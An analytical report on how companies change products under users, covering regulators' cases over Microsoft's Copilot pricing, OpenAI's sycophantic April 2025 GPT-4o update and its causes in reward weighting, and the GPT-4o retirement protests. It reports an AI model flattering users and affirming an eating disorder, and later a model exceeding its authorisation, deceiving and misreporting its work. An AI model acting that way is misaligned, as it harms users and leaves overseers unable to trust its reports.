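The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation into an Irish and an Italian Microsoft company on 26 June. It suspects that Microsoft gave customers information in fragments and did not make it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, an image-making program added at the same time. It also objects to the default, which moved customers to a more expensive plan unless they withdrew. The authority thinks this may be an aggressive practice, meaning one that unduly restricts freedom of choice. This part of the Italian case also covers the pressure a default can exert, while the Australian allegations concern what Microsoft told people.

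Microsoft said it was committed to complying with Italian consumer law and would cooperate, according to Calatayud's *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* (2026).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA says it is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading, and whether customers had the key facts about the plans and the difference in cost. It warns readers not to assume that Microsoft has broken the law. The CMA planned to gather evidence until December and publish its next update by the end of the year.

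Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* explains that the case relies on existing law on unfair commercial practices because new British subscription rules are not due until spring 2027. It adds that the CMA can now fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law. Microsoft was reviewing the regulator's concerns, according to Board Stewardship's *Microsoft Faces CMA Investigation Over Customer Information On 365 Plans*.

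The British and Italian customers were in a slightly better position than the first Australians. When the change reached them in January 2025, Microsoft had already mentioned Classic publicly and the off switch was available. The content of the emails to these customers matters more, and both regulators are still investigating.

### What customers could compare

Customers could object to the addition of Copilot because they could identify what had changed. Copilot had a name and a list of functions, and people could try it, switch it off or look up what it did. Even someone who had never used an AI assistant could understand that Word was getting one. In its defence, Microsoft disputes that Copilot is a single product, calling it "an umbrella brand" for AI functions that continue to develop. That description is fair, so someone who accepted Copilot in January 2025 had not seen everything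 Microsoft would later offer under that name. But they knew enough to decide whether they wanted an AI assistant in their Office programs.

An Australian customer on a Personal plan who would have chosen Classic paid A$50 a year too much, so Microsoft could work out the refund by subtraction. The harm of having an unwanted button in Word is harder to measure.

Most importantly, the old product still existed. Windows users who wanted security fixes without new functions were told that supporting many combinations was impractical. Yet Microsoft sold the public such a combination in the Classic plan, which had the same programs and storage as the plan with Copilot, and kept fixing it. Customers could therefore go back after the change and lose little beyond Copilot.

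But many people apparently didn't know this. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that the Office programs are essential to many people and that there are few substitutes for the whole package. Subscribers who thought their only alternative was to cancel would have felt they had no real choice, so we could infer little from their agreement to the new price about whether they wanted Copilot. We can't tell from renewal figures either, because they include both people who welcomed Copilot and people who never opened the email.

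### If the price had stayed the same

These regulators probably would not have acted over Copilot alone. Between its arrival and their renewal, customers had Copilot in their Office programs without having asked for it and at no extra charge, but neither case centres on that period. Slaughter and May describe it as part of the background to the British case, in which the CMA's questions are about what Microsoft told customers before they renewed. The Australian allegations likewise centre on the choice customers faced at renewal.

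A price increase also produces complaints. The ACCC says that consumer reports were critical in alerting it, particularly to the appearance of the Classic plan during cancellation. Many of the people who found the plan this way were cancelling because of the price. If Copilot had been added for free, far fewer would have tried to cancel, and the regulator might never have heard that Classic was offered there.

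But some of the legal objections don't depend on money. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft made three false statements, including that customers had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription. That statement would be false at any price if a plan without Copilot existed. The Italian authority's complaint that Microsoft did not make the addition of AI clear enough could also apply to a free change, although the authority ties it to people's decision to renew. A regulator could bring a case over a free change, but it would have more trouble showing what customers had lost.

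Competition law offers another route. In a separate inquiry into Microsoft's business software, the CMA is examining whether bundling and default settings limit customers' choices. Such an inquiry can cover free features, since a free product may still push out a rival's. But this one concerns the choices of businesses and public bodies, so it would do little for a household that simply dislikes having an assistant in Word.

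The Classic plan matters even more to the Australian case than the price does. If Microsoft had withdrawn the old plan when it added Copilot and raised the price, its emails would have been accurate in telling customers to accept the change or cancel. Customers would have had less choice, but the ACCC would have had no hidden plan to complain about. A rule against concealing alternatives protects customers only when the company still offers an alternative, and it gives a cautious company a reason to withdraw it.

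## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and unintentionally made it flatter users and agree with them. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first account thin but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

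### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The post appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

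Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

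Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the later and longer of OpenAI's two accounts, states that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

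OpenAI monitored early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It explained the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and published a longer account on 2 May.

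### How rewards for approval produce flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score combines several reward signals, each measuring something OpenAI wants, such as whether the answer is correct, safe or liked by users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

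An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer to a question about a doubtful business plan. The primary signal gives the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, and the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 4 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
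|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

One change that moves ten points of weight leaves the candid answer ahead, but two such changes put the flattering answer ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. Testing either change by itself would reveal no problem. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before it combines them. It also tests the combined model, but in this case it didn't test for flattery.

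OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company thinks these changes may have contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. According to the Times's simpler explanation, OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

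Earlier research makes this plausible. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed a set of human judgements about which of two answers was better. A match with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 per cent. The judgements also favoured truthful answers, so the bias towards agreement was modest.

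*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training can magnify a modest bias toward agreement. A reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences, learns to rate agreement highly. Training the assistant to score well with that reward model then makes it agree more, even with false premises. To prevent this, the paper proposes choosing, from all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one closest to what ordinary training would produce.

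Reinforcement learning does not always make a model more sycophantic. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) tested one reward model that didn't appear to make an assistant's feedback on poems more sycophantic. The effect depends on which preferences the reward model has learned and how heavily it weights them.

### The checks before release

OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users new versions and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The candidate that staff called HH did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

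The offline evaluations, which run on prepared questions without live users, generally looked good too. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, among other things. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

Staff experienced in shaping the model's behaviour also talked to it, a step OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. Accounts differ on how much they noticed. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and that its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected more specifically that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top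 language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, some people at OpenAI had identified the fault fairly precisely before the release.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update but had no score to support their concern. The company gave more weight to the good figures it did have and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

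The A/B test was unlikely to make up for the missing test, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in training, and a model that has learned to win approval will get good ratings. The test also did not show that users had agreed to be flattered. Users rate one answer at a time, and someone who is pleased to hear that their plan is brilliant may not know that the model would praise almost any plan, which would probably make them value the compliment less.

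Because HH brought people back more often, some users suspect that OpenAI wanted the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many people in online discussions considered it a deliberate business decision. One of them cited a line from an old GPT-4o system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe". The Times investigation shows that how often people returned had become an important measure by April 2025, and that OpenAI released a version that did well on it over the objections of the team responsible for tone. It doesn't show that anyone set out to make ChatGPT sycophantic.

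### What OpenAI told users, and what it could have told them

In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was now better at deciding when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics. The company also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The note left out the change that mattered most to users, and nobody could have inferred from it that ChatGPT would flatter them and endorse ideas such as a soggy cereal cafe.

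OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update more prominently because it expected fairly subtle effects, and that its release notes had contained too little information. The lack of detail was partly due to an older problem. In August 2024, OpenAI had jokingly headed an entry "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

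A longer note would not have solved this, because people consent to a change as it is described to them, and OpenAI's own description was wrong. If OpenAI had honestly told every user on 24 April what it expected from the update, it would have promised a more intuitive assistant, and anyone who accepted would have agreed to something other than what they got.

OpenAI could still have told users more about the update. It knew that it had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that some testers were uneasy, and it could have checked whether it had a test for flattery. People who join a medical trial accept a treatment whose effects nobody fully knows, but the researchers tell them so. ChatGPT's users took on a similar uncertainty without that warning. They could use custom instructions to ask the model to be blunter, but only if they had noticed the problem, and they couldn't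 restore the earlier version themselves.

Ordinary software has unknown faults as well. In October 2018 a Windows update deleted people's files, and no notice could have warned them about a fault Microsoft hadn't recognised. But people who discover that their files are missing know something is wrong, and will complain. Flattery is harder to recognise as a fault, especially for someone who enjoys it, and it had registered as an improvement in OpenAI's own measurements.

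### The rollback was also a forced update

OpenAI did not ask users before it changed the system prompt on Sunday or restored the earlier version on Monday. People who liked the new version had no way to keep it.

Most users probably welcomed the rollback, though the evidence is indirect. The Times writes that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but that leaves out everyone who didn't post about it, and people in the A/B test had preferred the update. Even so, a rule requiring each user's permission for every change would have worked badly here, because OpenAI would have had to leave the flattering version running for anyone who hadn't replied, including people who were asking it to praise their hunger. The argument for acting at once resembles the one for security patches, except that here the person most at risk is usually the user. A rollback also requires less adjustment than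 a new version, because people have already used the version they are getting back.

OpenAI chose which earlier version users got. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it restored one from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Much like Windows owners with a monthly update package, users could not take the improvements without the personality.

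The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The Times does not tie these cases to one version of the model, and HH, the April update, was in general use for less than a week, so withdrawing it can only have removed part of the danger.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did later

In its two accounts of the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight and might let volunteers try some updates early. It would also tell users about updates "whether 'subtle' or not", explain known limitations, and offer a choice of default personalities.

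OpenAI did add the personalities, and by January 2026 users could select a base style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emoji. These settings let users refuse part of a change in tone, although OpenAI can still replace the underlying model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, but the settings remained.

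OpenAI has been less consistent about explaining its updates. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it, and told users its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It also listed limitations in two other entries in that month's release notes, including that the upgraded voice mode might occasionally produce sounds resembling adverts or background music. But it listed none in its four entries about Instant models between February and May 2026, although each described changes to the style or tone of ChatGPT's answers, which is where the April 2025 update had gone wrong.

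OpenAI also took more than three weeks to explain a mistake it made in January 2026. When it shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January, it accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, so users who chose Extended got less reasoning than before. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February and explained the January changes in a release note that day.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH also remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

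In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the best evidence that the company will now hold back a model over its behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the model would go into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI had already published new alignment evaluations for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra. These test, among other things, whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within the task people have authorised.

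Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Jain and adds the Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

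This time OpenAI put the model's behaviour ahead of its gains elsewhere, as it had promised to do in May 2025. But the circumstances were different, because a model that exceeds its instructions while working by itself can do more immediate damage than one that flatters its users too much. OpenAI was also under public pressure. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, during a wider industry push to slow development. It is less clear that OpenAI would delay a routine chat update because a few testers disliked its tone.

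## Replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the users who objected

The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days, but GPT-4o itself was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. In that time, some people built their work around it and others came to think of it as a friend. When OpenAI replaced it, thousands of them asked for it back. Users of Replika, a companion app, had reacted similarly two years earlier.

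### Replika, 2023

Replika, made by the American company Luka, gives each user a companion to name, design and talk to. Some users treated theirs as a romantic partner, and paying users could engage in erotic role-play. In early February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka removed erotic role-play that month, and previously affectionate companions began to change the subject.

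Luka had removed one function, but many users felt they had lost the companion itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study in which users equated the change with their companion's death. They grieved, and they also felt betrayed because they knew a company had chosen to make the change.

A Harvard Business School team led by Julian De Freitas used the update as a natural experiment to study how users reacted, then ran further experiments to test their explanation. They found that the update made users feel their companion was no longer the same individual. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new companion compared with the original.

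*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) summarises other results from the same study. Users were more satisfied with their relationship with Replika than with their close friendships, and only close family ranked higher. About 37 per cent called their Replika a partner. These people had chosen an app designed for companionship, so the figures don't measure attachment to a general assistant.

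The study shows why a change like this is hard to describe. "We have removed erotic role-play" would have been an accurate notice, but a user who understood it might still not have known that the companion would seem like a stranger afterwards.

Luka partly reversed the change in March 2023 by letting people who had joined before February return to the January version. Newer customers stayed on the new one, which was sensible because they had never known the old companions.

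### Removed in August, restored within days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and by Wu's count it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. At the launch presentation, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

In its release note, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a simplification, "a single auto-switching system" that combined the best of the earlier models. It told paying customers that they could choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, but didn't mention the models that were no longer available to them.

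Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai quotes a creative professional who had used GPT-4o as a business partner and called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Another user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Within days Altman restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it. OpenAI made this correction quickly, whereas Microsoft took a year to tell Australian subscribers plainly about the Classic plan. But users on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back, and paying customers could keep it only as long as OpenAI chose to offer it. From September, OpenAI could also move emotional conversations to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

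On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several less popular models. The model whose removal had caused the protest got a shorter warning than GPT-5, whose retirement OpenAI had announced in November, three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Fifteen days is enough to try another model and copy some favourite conversations, but it seems short for someone halfway through writing a novel with GPT-4o, which is roughly the sort of use OpenAI said it had restored the model for.

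Organisations had more time to adjust. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on business and education plans could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April, about nine weeks after the announcement. Microsoft also gives organisations more time than households to prepare for changes to Windows.

### OpenAI's reasons, and the lawsuits

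OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It had since tried to build those qualities into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for tone and enthusiasm. It considered these improvements good enough to replace GPT-4o. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

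The 0.1 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't say who counts as a user. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so if the figure includes people on the free plan, the share among those who had the choice was higher. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying ones. The figure also leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o once a week but not on the day of the count. For every 100 million people who used ChatGPT in a day, 0.1 per cent is still 100,000 people who deliberately chose an old model.

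OpenAI had also influenced the figure by making newer models the default. But the default can't explain all of it, because people who loved GPT-4o knew where to find it, and the great majority of subscribers evidently did not care enough to look.

By then OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over the model. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Seven more suits, filed in California in November, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too quickly despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Four of the seven concerned people who had died by suicide.

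The retirement announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits or give safety as a reason, but safety seems to have mattered to people at OpenAI. Wu notes that in August 2025 the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o. In November an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. But one employee's opinion doesn't establish OpenAI's policy, and the timing of the retirement doesn't show whether safety was a reason.

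If safety was part of the decision, OpenAI should have told users, because the reason for retiring a model affects what they can reasonably ask for. Users who hear that too few people use a model can offer to pay more for it, while those who hear that it misses signs of suicidal thinking may decide to stop using it, or can at least argue about the evidence.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected 1,482 English-language X posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed and then restored GPT-4o. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it, and about 6 per cent described both. More than half did not fit any of the study's ten categories.

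People who relied on GPT-4o for work complained that OpenAI had thrown away the effort they had put into learning its quirks and adjusting their prompts to them. People who were attached to it often had a particular companion in mind. One, who called theirs Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," even though the app was the same and the old conversations were still there.

Lai then tested whether losing the choice of model had made the protest more political. Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, and to check whether it also used language about rights, consent or fair treatment. Such language appeared in 27.7 per cent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9 per cent of the others. Among the 31 most strongly worded posts, which used terms such as "forced" or "imposed", the rate was 51.6 per cent. Language about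 grief and friendship was not clearly more common in posts about lost choice.

Lai concludes that the coercive removal of choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into collective protest. This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The 51.6 per cent is 16 posts. Another 41 posts said in milder terms that OpenAI had taken a choice away, and they mentioned rights no more often than posts that said little or nothing about choice. Only the posts with the angriest vocabulary stood out, and a person who writes that a company "forced" a model on them is already close to complaining about rights. Lai acknowledges that the figures show an association, not a cause.

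Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to classify the posts. About 40 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done, and each could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
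|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Users' demands went beyond the slogan. In 46 per cent of the posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted access to GPT-4o. Almost 12 per cent included a request for a fair transition, with reasonable notice or an adequate replacement. Only about 1 per cent included a request for compensation or a similar remedy. Microsoft refunded a definite sum in the Australian case over Office, but a subscriber who had lost Rui had no such sum to claim.

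These percentages are approximate. Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons on 200 posts with one human reader. The reader's agreement with the models was moderate to good, depending on the category. Wu has not yet run the same checks on the demands.

Activity in Wu's sample was highest around the retirement in February 2026, even though OpenAI had given notice of it, unlike the removal in August 2025. Notice gives people time to organise, and most of these users wanted GPT-4o rather than a warning. They had a realistic hope of getting it back in August, but in February they were losing it for good.

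Both studies sampled people who had chosen to post under the protest slogan #keep4o, so they were unlikely to include users who preferred GPT-5, never noticed the change, or missed GPT-4o but kept quiet. Lai's 27 per cent is therefore a share of protest posts and can't be converted into a share of ChatGPT's users. A few busy accounts may also have had a large effect on the results, since accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each. OpenAI's usage figure, though vague, is a better guide to how many people still wanted GPT-4o, while Lai and Wu are more useful for understanding why they wanted it.

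The same problem affects the finding that few protesters wrote about moving to another service. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives. Lai contrasts this with Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, some of whose users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Lai's explanation is that GPT-4o's users thought of their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so leaving made no sense and protest was their only option. That fits the post about Rui. But people who had happily moved to a competitor would also have stopped posting under the hashtag, so their move would not appear in either study's data.

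### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters wrote that the newer models were cold and had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In March 2026 Keeman and Keeman published the first attempt to test this claim. They compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family.

A clinical psychologist wrote fourteen conversations of ten user messages each. In eight, the user had a mental health problem, such as panic attacks or persistent depression. In the other six, the user wanted company or tried to manipulate the model. The researchers sent the same messages to each model five times, with the same short instruction to be warm, helpful and honest about its limitations. A language model then scored each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six scales.

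| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models differed little in empathy, meaning how well they recognised and acknowledged what the user felt. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large about 11.5% of the time (p = 0.115). The newer models were clearly better at crisis detection, which means noticing signs of danger and responding properly. GPT-4o did best on advice safety, which means not giving harmful advice or advice best left to professionals.

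Some alarming moments don't show up in the averages. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o did better, scoring 9.68 for advice safety against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a shift in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. That conclusion goes too far. The test used GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers, and it ran through OpenAI's developer interface, without ChatGPT's instructions or its memory of earlier conversations. No human rated the replies. The judge is a commercial product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet validated it independently. All three models had a median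 empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the scale may have left little room for differences to show.

Keeman and Keeman also suggest why GPT-4o might have seemed warmer. Its replies varied more, so it may have occasionally shown unusual understanding that people remembered. However, the variation was large for crisis detection but slight for empathy, and o4-mini varied most on empathy yet did not become a favourite with users. They say this is because few people chatted with o4-mini, which is possible but untested.

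A simpler explanation is that people missed GPT-4o's manner. Two models can be equally sympathetic and sound very different, so a newer model's score of 8.83 would not satisfy a user who preferred how GPT-4o sounded. OpenAI accepted that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. The test is good evidence against the claim that newer models had stopped acknowledging people's feelings, but it didn't measure most of what people said they had lost.

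It does suggest that OpenAI could have described the replacement better. A notice could have said, "The new model is more likely to notice if you are in danger, and more willing to give advice that you should take to a doctor." That is easy to understand and would have mattered to people who confided in ChatGPT, although someone had to run the test before OpenAI could write it. Like Luka's hypothetical notice about role-play, it would have described a function correctly without addressing whether the companion would still seem the same.

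### A new model about twice a year

Since retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI has routinely replaced models in ChatGPT. It has said it will generally retire models two generations back. It has given more notice of each retirement than it gave for GPT-4o, but most of the recently retired models were available for a much shorter time.

| Model | Time in ChatGPT | Notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 months | 15 days |
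| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | 6 months | About 3 months |
| GPT-4.5 | 16 months | 30 days |
| o3 | 16 months | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Just under 6 months | About a month |
| GPT-5.6 | 5½ months | About a month |

Дорошенко, in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*, reported that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on every plan on 14 October 2026. The suggested replacement was GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of three versions that OpenAI had released broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reported that OpenAI is due to retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default, so anyone who took the suggested replacement in October would soon have to move again.

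Users are also protesting this retirement. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of the model consider GPT-6.2 inferior and that one described the change as painful. Neither report shows how many people feel this way. But GPT-5.6 had been generally available for less than five months when the reports were written, so some people evidently come to prefer the model they have in well under a year and a half.

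A rule based on generations gives users something to plan by, which they lacked in August 2025. But OpenAI decides how often a new generation appears, so subscribers can't work out in advance how long a model will last. If each numbered release counts as a generation, GPT-6.2 is the current one, GPT-6 is one back and GPT-5.6 is two back. The faster OpenAI releases models, the sooner it retires each one. Microsoft's support dates for Windows are more useful for planning, because they stay the same whatever Microsoft releases in the meantime.

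Organisations again get slightly more time to adapt than individual subscribers. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that these workspaces can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period, to finish a project or update their custom GPTs. A freelance translator on a Plus plan who has spent weeks adjusting prompts to one model has the same need for a transition period.

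### What it costs to keep an old model

OpenAI has to run an old AI model separately from its newer ones, whereas Microsoft's Classic plans shared their programs with the newer plans. The old model's weights take up memory on expensive processors that OpenAI could use for something else, and it needs enough capacity for its busiest hour even if hardly anyone uses it at other times. Engineers also have to keep it working with ChatGPT's tools and safety systems as those change. Each conversation therefore costs more when the model has few users.

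OpenAI hasn't published what it costs to keep an older model available, and its release notes refer only to serving newer models better. With a new model every few months, keeping every one forever would probably become absurdly expensive. But OpenAI kept running GPT-4o in business customers' custom GPTs until April 2026, and it still offered versions of the model to developers. Giving Plus subscribers those extra seven weeks would have taken more computing, but it wouldn't have required OpenAI to maintain a system it could otherwise have switched off.

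What users can fairly ask for depends on what they would lose. Someone with an unfinished project needs time, and three months would usually be enough. Someone who has built a way of working around a model also needs time, but has to adjust again at every retirement, now about twice a year. Better general performance may not make up for that repeated work. Wu points out that an average improvement can hide which users got worse results, and OpenAI's announcement gives only the total number who had moved.

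People who regard the model as a companion have the most to lose, and their claim is the hardest to satisfy because no notice period gives them what they want. Some of their attachment may come from the model's tendency to flatter, so a company that always kept whatever people were most attached to would have a reason to make its models more flattering. But a preference still matters if a product encouraged it, and OpenAI encouraged this one by advertising GPT-4o's natural conversation and selling the model for nearly two years. Lai argues that a company that cultivates a companion-like personality takes on a duty to plan how users' relationships with it end. Lai suggests archives, continued access for those who want it, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI's settings for warmth and tone are a limited version of the last option.

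Publishing the weights would give users the most. Almost 1,000 of the posts in Wu's sample, or 3.5 per cent of those that made a demand, asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which included open weights. Few people could run a model of that size at home, though, so most would depend on another company to host it. OpenAI would also reveal technology it may still use. And it could never withdraw the model again, which is a serious objection if the allegations in the lawsuits are even partly right.

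Letting existing users keep the old model, as Luka did, seems a better compromise. No new users would become attached to it, the cost of running it would fall as people stopped using it, and OpenAI could charge more for it. But the most attached users would still have the model that did worst at noticing a crisis in Keeman and Keeman's test. There is a fairly strong case for letting adults who know this stay with the model, provided that OpenAI can add protection, for instance by passing dangerous moments in a conversation to a safer model. OpenAI has been doing something like this since September 2025, and many of the same users objected to that too.

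## Changes behind an unchanged model name: safety routing in ChatGPT and quality faults in Claude

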